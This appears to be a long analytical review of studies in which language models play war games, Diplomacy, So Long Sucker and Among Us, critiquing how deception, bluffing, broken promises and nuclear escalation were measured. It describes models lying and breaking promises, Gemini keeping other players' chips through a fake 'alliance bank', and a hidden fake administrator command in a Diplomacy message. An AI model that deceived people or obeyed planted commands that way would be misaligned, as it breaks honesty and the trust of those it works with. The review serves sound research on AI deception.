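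Payne's main omission is a base rate, or how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them. If they did so on 27% of turns anyway, the threats had no effect. If the base rate was 10%, threats nearly tripled it, and if it was 40%, threats made opponents less likely to back down. The rates after conditional threats and after nuclear-level actions are so similar that opponents may have de-escalated on about a quarter of turns whatever happened, but that is a guess.

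GPT-5.2's games would be a poor source for the comparison because it made a conditional threat on roughly six turns out of seven, leaving few turns without one. Claude threatened on fewer than one turn in five, so its games have many more. Even then, a fair comparison would need turns at a similar level of crisis, because players probably threaten more when the situation is already dangerous.

The count also records some successful threats as failures. In one game, Claude warned Gemini that any nuclear launch against its territory would bring an "immediate and overwhelming response". If Gemini had continued a conventional attack without launching, the threat would have succeeded, but Payne's method would have recorded no de-escalation. A better method would check whether the opponent did what the threat was meant to stop.

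The 27% figure also doesn't show how many threats were bluffs, because it doesn't measure whether the sender carried them out. Some threats were too vague to test. For example, GPT-5.2 once promised "appropriate measures" if its opponent advanced further or used nuclear weapons, and almost any response would have fit that description.

Payne argues that GPT-5.2 weakened its credibility by threatening often and rarely acting. Opponents' comments support this, including an assessment by Claude that GPT-5.2 was a systematic bluffer. But opponents de-escalated after 29% of Claude's threats and 27% of GPT-5.2's, so there is little sign that Claude's supposedly greater credibility made its threats work better.

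### Nuclear threats and nuclear use

The 25% figure for nuclear-level actions covers everything from Nuclear Signaling upwards. Only about a tenth of the 268 actions reached 450 points, and most were announcements, deployments, tests and threats.

In his article, Payne writes that opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after a model used tactical nuclear weapons. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) also gives 25% as the rate after nuclear use. But for tactical nuclear use, the paper itself gives 18% in the main text and 14% (4 out of 28) in the appendix. These two figures may differ by a single case, since 5 out of 28 would be 18%.

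Even the smaller figures don't isolate nuclear use, because the 450-point cutoff also includes the two strategic threats, in which a state targets cities or prepares a strike without firing. With only 28 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 31%, so these results don't establish that opponents resisted nuclear strikes more than nuclear threats.

The 28 cases also exclude actions that ended the game, because there was no next turn in which to observe a response. Most games ended in a knockout, so some of the most effective uses of force are missing. Those actions would not be evidence of deterrence, but omitting them makes nuclear escalation look less useful to the player than it was.

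### Whether deception won the games

Claude won every game without a deadline, and GPT-5.2 won most of the games that had one. The next table gives each model's wins and losses, excluding games against itself, and the average value of its actions.

| Model | Record, no deadline | Average action | Record, deadline | Average action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 187 | 2–4 | 198 |
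| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 78 | 6–2 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 183 | 3–5 | 180 |

In both conditions, the model with the highest average action won the most games, as the territory rule would produce even if every signal were honest. GPT-5.2 lost when it averaged 78 points and won when it averaged 200, and that increase would matter even if its opponents held no false beliefs.

Claude's average was only slightly higher than Gemini's in games without a deadline, yet Claude won all three games between them. An average doesn't show how much a player can gain by making one very large move at the right time. In Claude's game against itself, one copy was close to defeat on turn 5. Two turns later, it made a Strategic Nuclear Threat (850) while the other made only a Nuclear Threat (350), and the first copy won.

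Deception could help a player create such a gap, because an opponent that expects restraint may choose a lower action than it otherwise would. The final score can't show whether this happened.

The models' overall results don't support a simple link between false signals and winning, though three models are too few to rule one out. Gemini, whose actions departed from its signals most often, finished last with four wins and eight losses. GPT-5.2's actions matched its signals most often, and it won half of its games.

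A more direct test would rerun each game from just before a large escalation, with the sender's recorded signals changed to match its past actions and the actions themselves left unchanged. If the opponent still made the same forecast and the same move, the false signals had made no difference. If the opponent became more cautious, the false signals had probably helped the sender, and the change in territory would show by how much.

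### Deadlines and other differences between scenarios

GPT-5.2 took an action valued at 450 or more in all of its games with a deadline, but in only 17% of those without one. Payne suggests that the model's training made it reluctant to escalate until the only alternative was certain defeat.

This is plausible and fits the theory that a known last round changes what a player should do. But in the tournament, Payne did not test any scenario both with and without a deadline. The games without deadlines used the alliance scenario and two about a rising power challenging a dominant one. The games with deadlines used the minerals dispute, a feared first strike, a threat to the regime's survival and a military standoff.

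Some of the deadline scenarios encouraged nuclear use in other ways. The first-strike prompt told players that survival required "decisive nuclear action". The regime-survival prompt mentioned the taboo against nuclear weapons and then said that all options must be considered. GPT-5.2 may have been responding to these instructions as much as to the time limit.

Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from the rest of the scenario, though he thinks the consistency of each model's behaviour points to time pressure. He also mentions earlier first-strike rounds without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 held back. That is the right kind of comparison, but he gives no figures for those rounds, and his list of tournament games without deadlines includes no first-strike games.

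The uneven schedule affects the overall ranking too. Claude played 12 games against other models, half of them without a deadline, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini played a third of theirs without one. GPT-5.2's overall win rate of 50% would fall to about 38% if both conditions counted equally.

Payne notes that 21 games are too few to establish all of his findings with statistical confidence, that the scenarios cover only a few possible crises, and that newer models may behave differently. *Trigger-Happy AI?* points out that Claude Sonnet 4 already had a successor when GPT-5.2 came out. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* reported that the study had not been peer-reviewed.

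### Tests with other models

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of Payne's game with newer models. Two studies from August 2026 put models in related situations, but neither has them exchange signals with a live opponent.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single decision in the last round of a contest. Each model advises a nuclear-armed country against an opponent without nuclear weapons. Launching wins immediately, and the opponent can't retaliate. The prompt includes the leaders' expectation of winning and doesn't mention civilians or moral concerns.

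GPT-5.2 launched in all 30 English-language runs of each version, including the one in which its side was far ahead and would have won without launching. Its restraint in Payne's open-ended games was therefore not a general refusal to use nuclear weapons. But Touchent's version combines a final round with a guaranteed win, so it can't show which of the two mattered.

The Claude models varied more. In English, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 97% of runs when its side was losing badly, 93% when the sides were level and 40% when it was far ahead. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of runs when losing and never when level or far ahead. With a Japanese prompt, Sonnet 4.6's rate when the sides were level fell from 93% to 17%. Claude Sonnet 4's behaviour in the crisis game may therefore not be a reliable guide to later Claude models, or even to the same model in another language.

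*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 76 escalation scenarios in which they chose between courses of action. Depending on the model, they chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers. No model chose to use them more than 1.9% of the time.

In Payne's game, at least 41% of decisions were at the level of Nuclear Signaling or above. The territory rule may partly explain the difference from Jensen and colleagues' results, but the comparison can't isolate its effect. Their study used different scenarios and mostly different models, and those models made single choices instead of responding to an opponent over many turns.

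Their study also repeated every question five times, with the answers in a random order. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Payne had six games for each pair of models and seven scenarios to cover, which left little room for repeats. A small change in one early decision could change the course of a long game, so some of his winners might lose if the same two models replayed the scenario.

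## How a model misreads a threat and is caught off guard

GPT-5.2 won three of Payne's crisis games with a move far more severe than its opponent had forecast. In each game, GPT-5.2 had earlier threatened nuclear action and then held back. Its opponents described its past behaviour fairly accurately but wrongly predicted that it would hold back again.

The table compares each forecast with GPT-5.2's move. The numbers are values on the game's escalation ladder, where all-out nuclear war is 1000.

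| Scenario | Loser | Turn and deadline | Loser's forecast | GPT-5.2's choice | Action after any accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standoff | Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 of 12 | 250 | 850 | 850 |
| Regime Survival | Gemini 3 Flash | 19 of 20 | 100 | 725 | 1000 |
| First Strike | Gemini 3 Flash | 5 of 15 | 350 | 950 | 1000 |

### Three surprise defeats

On turn 11 of the Standoff, Claude led by 3.98 points and needed a lead of 5 to win outright. GPT-5.2 had recently made a nuclear threat that it did not carry out, and Claude thought GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. Claude also warned that "desperation may override those constraints", but it forecast only a Nuclear Demonstration, such as a test explosion. GPT-5.2 instead threatened Claude's major cities and won the game.

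A better forecast might have prevented Claude's defeat. Claude had made the same threat in other games, and matching GPT-5.2's move would have left no gap for the territory rule to reward. But Payne doesn't report what Claude did on that turn, so it is unclear how much the forecast contributed to the loss.

In Regime Survival, GPT-5.2 moved tactical nuclear weapons forward on turn 17, as it had announced. On turn 18, it announced a Nuclear Threat (350) but launched only a conventional assault (80). Gemini noted a consistent gap between GPT-5.2's words and actions and concluded that GPT-5.2 was bluffing. Gemini forecast all-out conventional war for turn 19, but GPT-5.2 chose an Expanded Nuclear Campaign, which meant several tactical nuclear strikes and a threat of strategic ones. The game's accident rule then turned this into Strategic Nuclear War.

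GPT-5.2 honestly announced a limited campaign on turn 19, and only the accident made the announcement look false. Gemini probably never saw it, because the game ended before the next turn's record. In the usual account, GPT-5.2 makes the announcement and then launches an all-out attack, and some of Payne's footnotes also say that it chose all-out war.

The earlier record, especially turn 18, misled Gemini. GPT-5.2's words on that turn were stronger than its action, as in a bluff, but the mismatch made Gemini less cautious, so the effect was closer to that of feigned restraint. The reasoning Payne quotes from GPT-5.2 on turn 19 is about the deadline and its loss of territory, and doesn't mention exploiting its reputation.

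In First Strike, each side read in its prompt that the other was about to attack and that whoever struck first would probably survive. On turn 5, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's "'crying wolf' behaviour may mask the actual transition to a strategic strike", but still forecast a Nuclear Threat. GPT-5.2 chose a Final Nuclear Warning, in which a state prepares a strategic strike and offers a last chance to avoid it. An accident then raised GPT-5.2's action one step, to all-out war.

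Gemini was therefore right to expect a threat but misjudged its scale. GPT-5.2 had not chosen to launch a strategic strike. The deadline was also ten turns away, so last-round pressure explains this surprise less well than the other two. The prompt had given both sides a reason to strike from the beginning.

### The accident rule

Payne added accidents to imitate miscommunication, unauthorised action and technical failure. When a player chooses an action valued at 125 or more, the game has a 5% to 15% chance of moving it up the ladder by one to three steps. The chance rises with the assessed risk of miscalculation. Only the player whose action changes learns that it was an accident. Accidents happened 46 times across 18 of the 21 games and affected about one in six nuclear-level actions.

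*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the rule because accidents could only make actions more severe. The mildest action an accident could affect was just nine steps below all-out nuclear war, and accidents produced two of the tournament's three all-out wars. The post also objects that Payne's totals for each model include these accidents, and that he describes GPT-5.2 as willing to reach a level it never chose.

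The criticism is right about who chose what, but it doesn't make GPT-5.2 look restrained, since its choice on turn 19 still involved several nuclear strikes. Nor does the accident excuse Gemini's forecast, which was already 625 points too low before the accident increased the error to 900. The accident may not have affected the result, because Payne's description of a turn puts the territory calculation before the accident. If the code follows that order, GPT-5.2 would have gained the same territory without it.

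The post also suggests that Claude avoided all-out war partly through luck, and a rough calculation supports this. Claude reached 850 ten times, and an accident of two or three steps from there would have caused all-out war. If accidents happened 10% of the time and were equally likely to be one, two or three steps, Claude had about an even chance of causing at least one such war. However, Claude never chose all-out war.

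News reports got the accidents wrong in opposite ways. Tom's Hardware, in the headline of *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games*, described all three strategic strikes as launches by the models. Live Science reported that no model had voluntarily chosen all-out war. In fact, Gemini chose it once, on turn 4 of a First Strike game against GPT-5.2.

Accidents also made a player's past actions a less reliable guide to its intentions. The game prompted models to consider disclosing their accidents, but none told an opponent that an escalation was unintended. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. After one accident by Claude, for example, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent had a consistent bias towards escalation. Accidents were common enough that a careful opponent should have considered whether an escalation was accidental.

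### How large the forecast errors were

In the table, the average forecast error ignores direction, while the bias is the average of the actual value minus the forecast. A positive bias means the model's forecasts were, on average, milder than the moves it faced.

| Forecaster | Average error | Bias | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% |
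| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% |

Claude made about 11 severe underestimates, Gemini about 14 and GPT-5.2 about 31. Gemini usually overestimated how aggressive its opponents would be, but it still made two of the worst underestimates.

GPT-5.2 guessed too low more often than the other models, but by less. When it guessed too low, it was off by an average of 135 points, compared with 172 for Claude and 179 for Gemini. Combined with the average errors and biases, these figures imply that GPT-5.2 guessed too low about half the time, and the other two about a quarter of the time.

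The table doesn't cleanly rank the models' forecasting skill, because they faced different opponents. About 40 turns of GPT-5.2's record came from a game against itself in which neither side went above 125, so it had little chance to make a severe underestimate. Some of the largest errors may also include accidents that nobody could have predicted. Payne gives no simple baseline, such as the accuracy of always predicting that the opponent will repeat its last move.

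### Why a record of empty threats can mislead

Suppose an opponent has made five threats and carried out none of them. A simple way to estimate the chance that it will carry out the next one is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of threats carried out and two to the total number:

(0 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 1/7

The rule assumes that every threat has the same chance of being genuine and that, before the first threat, every value of that chance was equally likely.

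Now suppose that there are two equally common types of opponent. One never strikes. The other strikes only if it is losing when the deadline arrives. Before the deadline, both types make empty threats and leave exactly the same record. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the opponent is the type that strikes at the deadline is

(½ × 1)/(½ × 1 + ½ × 1) = ½

If the opponent is losing at the deadline, the chance of a strike is therefore 1 in 2, not 1 in 7. After 50 empty threats, Laplace's rule would give 1 in 52, but the correct chance would still be 1 in 2.

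This difference can change what a player should do. Suppose that precautions use up 1 point and prevent a surprise that would lose the player 5. They are worth taking if the chance of a strike is above 1 in 5. A player who relied on Laplace's rule would skip them, while one who considered the deadline would take them.

The five empty threats do provide some information. If there were a third type of opponent, as common as each of the others, that carried out each threat half the time, it would have a 1 in 32 chance of making five empty threats in a row. After those five threats, the probability that the player faces this type would fall from 1 in 3 to 1 in 65. The record almost rules out the third type, but it doesn't help the player distinguish between the other two.

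The answer of 1 in 2 assumes that those two types are equally common. If only 10% of opponents would strike at a deadline, the chance would stay at 10%, lower than Laplace's estimate. The player has to estimate the share who would strike from the opponent's incentives or its behaviour at earlier deadlines. Payne describes no memory that carries over between games, so his models probably had no record of how GPT-5.2 behaved at other deadlines.

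### Four mistakes in the losers' reasoning

The mistake in the calculation above is to assume that behaviour will continue after incentives change. Claude made the same mistake in another loss to GPT-5.2, a contest over minerals that ended on turn 15. GPT-5.2 had launched conventional assaults for five turns in a row, exactly as announced, and Claude forecast another (80). But GPT-5.2 was behind and wrote that there was "no future turn to recover". It used a tactical nuclear weapon (450) and won. The record Claude relied on contained no false signals, so even an honest opponent can catch a model off guard.

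GPT-5.2's restraint was conditional. On turn 7 of a Standoff game against Claude, it wrote that it would not start a nuclear spiral while conventional responses remained available. An opponent that saw only its actions couldn't tell that conditional restraint from a firm refusal to use nuclear weapons.

A model can also misread an opponent by assuming it is equally cautious. On turn 2 of a Standoff game, GPT-5.2 predicted that Claude would try border incursions (50), but Claude moved nuclear weapons forward (175). When Claude went further than it had signaled in another game, GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration". Payne calls this projection because GPT-5.2 seemed not to consider that Claude might be doing so deliberately.

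Projection could explain GPT-5.2's positive bias, but so could relying too heavily on opponents' past behaviour. A better test would check whether GPT-5.2's forecasts resembled its own next moves more than its opponents' past moves. Projection is a weaker explanation for Gemini's defeats, since Gemini had itself chosen all-out war in another game.

A model can also notice a danger without changing its forecast. Gemini suspected that repeated false alarms might hide a real attack, and Claude recognized that desperation might make GPT-5.2 less restrained. Payne concludes that the models saw the risk but could not act on it.

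This is hard to judge because each model had to name a single action and rate its confidence as high, medium or low. If Gemini thought there was a 60% chance of a Nuclear Threat and a 40% chance of something much worse, it was right to name the Nuclear Threat. Its warning might have raised the probability of the worse outcome without changing which move was most likely. Asking for a probability for each option, as Kingston and colleagues did with hidden cards, would settle the question.

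Overconfidence when ahead contributed to Claude's defeat in the Standoff. Claude called its position dangerous but also thought it was close to total victory. Its lead of 3.98 points was far from safe. The lead changed hands in 17 of the 21 games, and players who trailed by at least half a point improved their position on 53% of turns. In Claude's game against itself, the winning copy had trailed by 3.95 points. Claude's lead also made GPT-5.2 more dangerous, because GPT-5.2 would probably have lost if it had held back.

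### Crediting people with too much rationality

Before its defeat in Regime Survival, Gemini dismissed all-out nuclear war as "economic suicide" for its opponent, GPT-5.2. It missed the danger partly because it expected GPT-5.2 to be too sensible to risk it. Models can also overestimate how rational people are, though in a number game this makes them guess too low.

*Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) tested five models with a game in which each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100. The winner is whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average, such as two thirds. If people picked at random, the average would be about 50, so a player who thought one step ahead would pick 33. A player who expected everyone else to pick 33 would pick 22, and further steps lead towards the equilibrium at 0. Most people stop well before that, so a player who picks 0 against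 them usually loses.

Alekseenko and colleagues described groups of people from earlier experiments to each model and asked it for 50 guesses in each of 16 scenarios. The models did not play against those people, but they usually picked lower numbers than people had in the earlier experiments. The researchers concluded that models tend to see their competitors as more sophisticated than human players do. The Daily Star's newspaper article on the study, *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*, put the conclusion more strongly.

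But a guess below the human average isn't necessarily a mistake, because the winning number is also below the average. The table shows estimated winning numbers for four games with about 18 players, calculated by multiplying the human average by the fraction in the rules.

| Opponents and fraction | Human average | Winning number | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
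|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students in various subjects, 1/2 | 27.1 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Students in various subjects, 2/3 | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students, 2/3 | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Game theory conference audiences, 2/3 | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

Llama guessed too low in all four games, which fits the claim that it expected too much rationality from the other players. GPT-4o guessed too high in three. Of the 20 model averages, 11 were below the winning number and nine were above. The newspaper's headline therefore describes some of these models much better than others. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

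The prompt also told each model that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents. A model's guess may therefore partly reflect how it predicted a member of that group would play, not just what it predicted the others would do. The researchers mentioned no prize, although the original experiments had offered people various incentives.

With two players, the lower number always wins, so there is no need to predict the opponent's choice. If the choices are 30 and 60, for example, the average is 45 and two thirds of that is 30. A player who picks 0 can tie but never lose. The researchers used GPT-4o to classify the models' 500 explanations for the two-player games, and it classified none as recognising this. The models often tried to predict the opponent's choice instead.

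*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports that people also adjust their play, picking lower numbers against language models than against other people. Those with strong strategic reasoning were especially likely to do this. The adjustment may be sensible, given how low some models guess.

*Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that humans outperformed language models in a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide their forces among several battlefields. That result alone doesn't show that the models misread their opponents, since they may simply have divided their forces badly.

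### Possible remedies

A record of past behaviour and instructions to reflect on it are not enough to prevent these mistakes. Payne's models had a five-turn record and had to assess the opponent's credibility, their own forecasting ability and the risk of miscalculation. In one game, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, then made a Strategic Nuclear Threat on the same turn. The tournament included no games without these prompts, so they may still have helped a little.

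Describing the opponent more fully might help. In Alekseenko and colleagues' study, every model adjusted its guesses in the expected direction in all five comparisons that varied the opponents. When the fraction was one half, GPT-4o's average guess was 9.4 against people who did well on a test of careful reasoning and 22.8 against people who did badly. The effect was not completely reliable, since a slight rewording of the prompt reversed one of these differences for GPT-4o mini.

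However, those descriptions were about reasoning ability, and predicting a nuclear threat depends more on what the opponent stands to lose. Claude knew about the deadline in the Standoff and still made a poor forecast. A description might be more useful if it prompted the model to work out what an opponent expecting to lose on the next turn would do.

Training a model to learn from its opponent's past moves could have the same weakness as Laplace's rule. Murgoci and colleagues' poker program adapted well to flawed players, but those players never changed their strategies. To learn how deadlines affect opponents, a model would need examples of opponents who changed their behaviour as the end approached.

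Researchers could test several remedies by returning to the turn before each surprise and asking the loser for a new forecast. One version could ask for probabilities across the whole ladder. Another could give the model its opponent's prompt and ask what it would do in that position. A third could include examples of the opponent's behaviour at earlier deadlines. They should score the answers against the action GPT-5.2 chose, before any accident changed it.

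The test should also include turns when the opponent held back. A model that always forecast the worst would never face an unexpected escalation, but it might start conflicts with opponents who did not intend to attack. Gemini already overestimated its opponents by an average of 55 points, so telling it to expect more aggression could make its forecasts worse.

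## Lies and broken promises in games with several players

The crisis games had only two players, so neither could find allies. When three or more players compete, two weak ones can combine against a strong one, and a player without allies usually loses. Players therefore promise to attack someone together or not to attack each other. But normally only one of them can win, so each has a reason to break its promises eventually.

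A player who betrays an ally can also lose the help of onlookers. Suppose a player can gain 10 points by attacking an ally whose future help is worth 6. If nobody else is involved, the attacker comes out 4 points ahead. If two onlookers see the attack and each withdraws future help worth 3 points, the attacker loses 12 points to gain 10. If each onlooker has only a 50% chance of finding out, the expected loss falls to 9 points and the attack is worthwhile again.

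When promises are private, onlookers find it harder to judge a player's honesty because they see the attack but not the promise it broke. The victim can tell them about the promise, but anyone who has just lost territory might make the same complaint even if it were false.

### Cicero and the game of Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each controlling a European power before the First World War, try to capture more than half of the map's 34 supply centres. Players negotiate each turn and then submit their orders at the same time. Pairs of players talk in private and their agreements aren't binding, so building long-term trust can be critical, as *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) points out.

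In 2022, Meta presented Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy by combining a fairly small language model with a separate planner. The planner chose moves, and the language model then wrote messages that reflected them. In an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average.

This design kept Cicero's messages close to its plans, but the planner could revise those plans after a message had gone out. Meta's researchers described Cicero as largely honest. The Washington Post called it "adept at negotiation and trickery". In a 2024 survey of AI deception, Peter Park and colleagues cited a game in which Cicero agreed with Germany to attack England and then promised to help England defend itself.

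The disagreement is partly about definitions, since Ward's definition does not count an honest change of plan as deception. That defence applies to many of Cicero's broken promises, but not to an offer of protection it made after agreeing to attack.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often Cicero broke its promises. The researchers ran 24 games with two to four people in each, and Cicero played the remaining powers. People entered their planned moves before the talks began, and they labelled their own lies and the messages they suspected were lies. A program translated messages into moves so the researchers could compare what players had agreed to do with what they did.

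| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments, share of messages | Persuasion attempts that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 6,960 | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 0.6% | 7.0% |

An attempt at persuasion counted as successful if the recipient made a suggested move that it had not already planned. People were about twice as good as Cicero at persuading other people. They also seemed to break more commitments than Cicero, but that result is less certain because only about half of the broken commitments that the program flagged were real, and it missed more than a quarter of the real ones.

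People lied to Cicero more often than to each other. They labelled 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies (about 5%), compared with 45 of their messages to other people (2%). Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players expected Cicero not to hold a grudge. If so, the players saw less risk in betraying someone who would not retaliate.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if all players had been equally good. It also averaged more supply centres than the human players did with each of the seven powers.

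Cicero's success came mostly from its tactics. In 180 further games between seven copies of Cicero, only three of the copies could send messages. The most useful form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres compared with sending random messages from old games, and the true effect could have been zero. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. Cicero was strong at tactics but negotiated less well than people, so its victories are poor evidence that deception wins at Diplomacy.

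### Promises by newer models in Diplomacy

Cicero needed special training, but ordinary language models can now play the whole game from a text description of the board. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had each model play France against six copies of a small model called Devstral-Small. For four of the models, they used GPT-4o to find France's promises over eight games and check them against France's next orders. The four models broke between 35% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51% (Kimi K2) of their promises. The table shows how often each model broke each kind of promise.

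| Model | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To join an attack | To support another player's units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Mistral-Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Kimi K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

These rates are not comparable with Cicero's, which are shares of all messages and not of promises.

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understood the strategic drawbacks of each promise, keeping those with little downside and breaking those that limited their freedom. But incompetence could produce much of the same pattern. A player can stay neutral by doing nothing, whereas supporting an ally requires one particular legal order. The models rarely used support orders and often got them wrong when they did. GPT-4o also counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so a model that tried to help but got the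 order wrong could appear to have betrayed its ally.

Kimi's record on promises not to attack is better evidence of betrayal, because a player can keep such a promise just by leaving its neighbour alone. Kimi broke these promises more than twice as often as Gemini, but it may have planned to keep some of them when it made them.

These figures don't measure how much a lie helped the model that told it, but the models' overall results offer a rough check. Duffy and colleagues scored each model on survival, territory and early victory. Kimi scored 40.6 and Gemini 39.5, a difference well within the margin of error, so the model that broke the most promises had no clear advantage over the one that broke the fewest.

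Another experiment tested lying directly. Every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and the model playing Turkey was told to improve its relations by a particular method. Mistral-Small played all the other powers. Lies worked 11% of the time, while a fake administrator's command hidden in a message worked 31% of the time. Lies and sincere apologies both did better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy.

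In this test, a lie "worked" if another power stopped calling Turkey an enemy. That is evidence about belief or goodwill, but the researchers did not measure whether Turkey then kept more territory. Turkey was also told to lie, so the test does not show how often models choose to lie.

OpenAI's o3 stayed on friendly terms with other players while building a large army, but this friendliness may have lowered its score. It scored about the same as Kimi when the models could talk, but led by 3.1 points when they couldn't. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its allies. Even if they are right, o3 might not have gained by lying, because the other players might have turned on it.

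*Should I Trust You?* (2025) acknowledges that the benefits of deception in Diplomacy are hard to quantify. It uses Cicero's estimates of how good a position is to flag proposals likely to be deceptive. Researchers could use similar estimates to measure how much a lie helps the liar. They would record the victim's planned orders before the talks, as Wongkamjan and colleagues did, then compare the liar's position under those orders with its position under the orders the victim chose after hearing the lie.

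### The alliance bank in So Long Sucker

So Long Sucker, a game designed in 1950 by John Nash and three other game theorists, makes betrayal almost unavoidable. Four players take turns adding coloured chips to piles, and a player who matches the chip below captures the pile. Players who run out of chips must ask others for help or leave the game, and the last one left wins.

*We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* is the developer's informal account of 162 games played in January 2026 by Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B. Gemini sometimes offered to hold other players' chips for safekeeping and called the arrangement an "alliance bank". It promised to return the chips but kept them, announced that the bank had closed and went on to win.

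The developer writes that Gemini "never technically lied" and relied on omission and framing. But a promise to return chips is false if the player never means to keep it, however official the arrangement sounds. How confidently we can say that Gemini planned this from the start depends on how reliable its private reasoning is as evidence of intent.

The main numerical claim is that the rankings reversed as games became longer. GPT-OSS won 67% of games with three chips per player, and Gemini won 90% of games with seven. The developer's forum post, *So Long Sucker*, concludes that simple tests underestimate models' ability to deceive. However, the two figures come from different conditions. Apart Research's *Deception Scales*, a summary of 146 of the games, separates silent games from those where players could talk.

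| Type of game | Gemini 3 Flash won | GPT-OSS 120B won |
|---|---|---|
| Three chips, silent | 9% | 67% |
| Three chips, talking | 35% | 33% |
| Seven chips, silent | 70% | 20% |
| Seven chips, talking | 90% | 10% |

The 67% comes from silent games and the 90% from games with talk. Gemini did much better in longer games under both conditions, but it won 70% of the long, seven-chip games even when nobody could talk, so most of its success didn't require lies. Talking may have helped it further, but the seven-chip percentages are all multiples of ten, which suggests that there were only ten games of each type and that the difference between 70% and 90% is two games.

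Longer games don't always favour a player who betrays others. In a study of repeated games described in 404 Media's *Gemini is strict and punitive while ChatGPT is catastrophically cooperative, researchers say*, Gemini models did relatively worse over longer periods, because their betrayals were more likely to end an opponent's trust for good. In So Long Sucker, by contrast, some victims are eliminated before they can retaliate.

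The developer also ran 16 games between four copies of Gemini. The copies never mentioned an alliance bank, but they mentioned "rotation", an arrangement for taking fair turns, 377 times, compared with 12 in the other games. The developer infers that Gemini cooperates with equals and exploits weaker players.

Gemini talked differently in these games, but the reason is uncertain. Four copies of one model may simply settle on the same plan easily. The absence of the bank is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Gemini mentioned the bank only 23 times in the main set of games, and one scam could account for several mentions. Four identical players would each win about 25% of games however much they lied, so the even win rates that the developer cites don't show how much the copies lied.

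An expanded version of *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* adds 605 games in which one person faced three models. People won 88% of them, and Gemini 3 Flash won 3.7% of its games. The developer concludes that the models' deception works on other models but not on people, but the bank came up only seven times in these games, so they give little evidence of whether it would deceive people.

Conflict between the models explains the result at least as well. When a model captured a pile and chose a player to harm, it chose another model 86% of the time, compared with the 67% expected if it had chosen at random among its three opponents. The person could often wait while the models weakened each other.

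Other parts of the analysis also warrant caution. The 237 "gaslighting phrases" attributed to Gemini include 67 uses of "obviously" and 89 of "look at the board", neither of which is necessarily misleading. Apart Research lists nine cases in which GPT-OSS's private thoughts contradicted its public messages, but also says that the model never used the tool for recording such thoughts. In *Which AI Lies Best?*, an online discussion of the project, the developer acknowledged using language models to help write the web page but defended the underlying data.

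### Deceiving and detecting in hidden-role games

In the hidden-role game Among Us, most players are crewmates, who win by finishing their tasks or by voting out every impostor. The impostors secretly kill crewmates and win once there are as many impostors as living crewmates. When someone reports a body, the surviving players discuss what they saw and vote on whom to eject.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) used Among Us to rate models with a score called Deception Elo. Elo ratings, which come from chess, rise when a player wins, and by more when the opponent is strong. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) cite that work as evidence that reasoning models are often good at producing deception but worse at detecting it. They say that studies of other hidden-role games have found similar gaps.

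Comparing a model's skill at deceiving with its skill at detecting deception is only meaningful if the comparison accounts for how much the rules favor one side. Suppose that in games between average players, impostors win 70% of the time and crewmates win 30%. A model that wins 75% of its games as an impostor and 35% as a crewmate is then five percentage points better than average in each role, though its win rates alone may make it look much better at deceiving than detecting.

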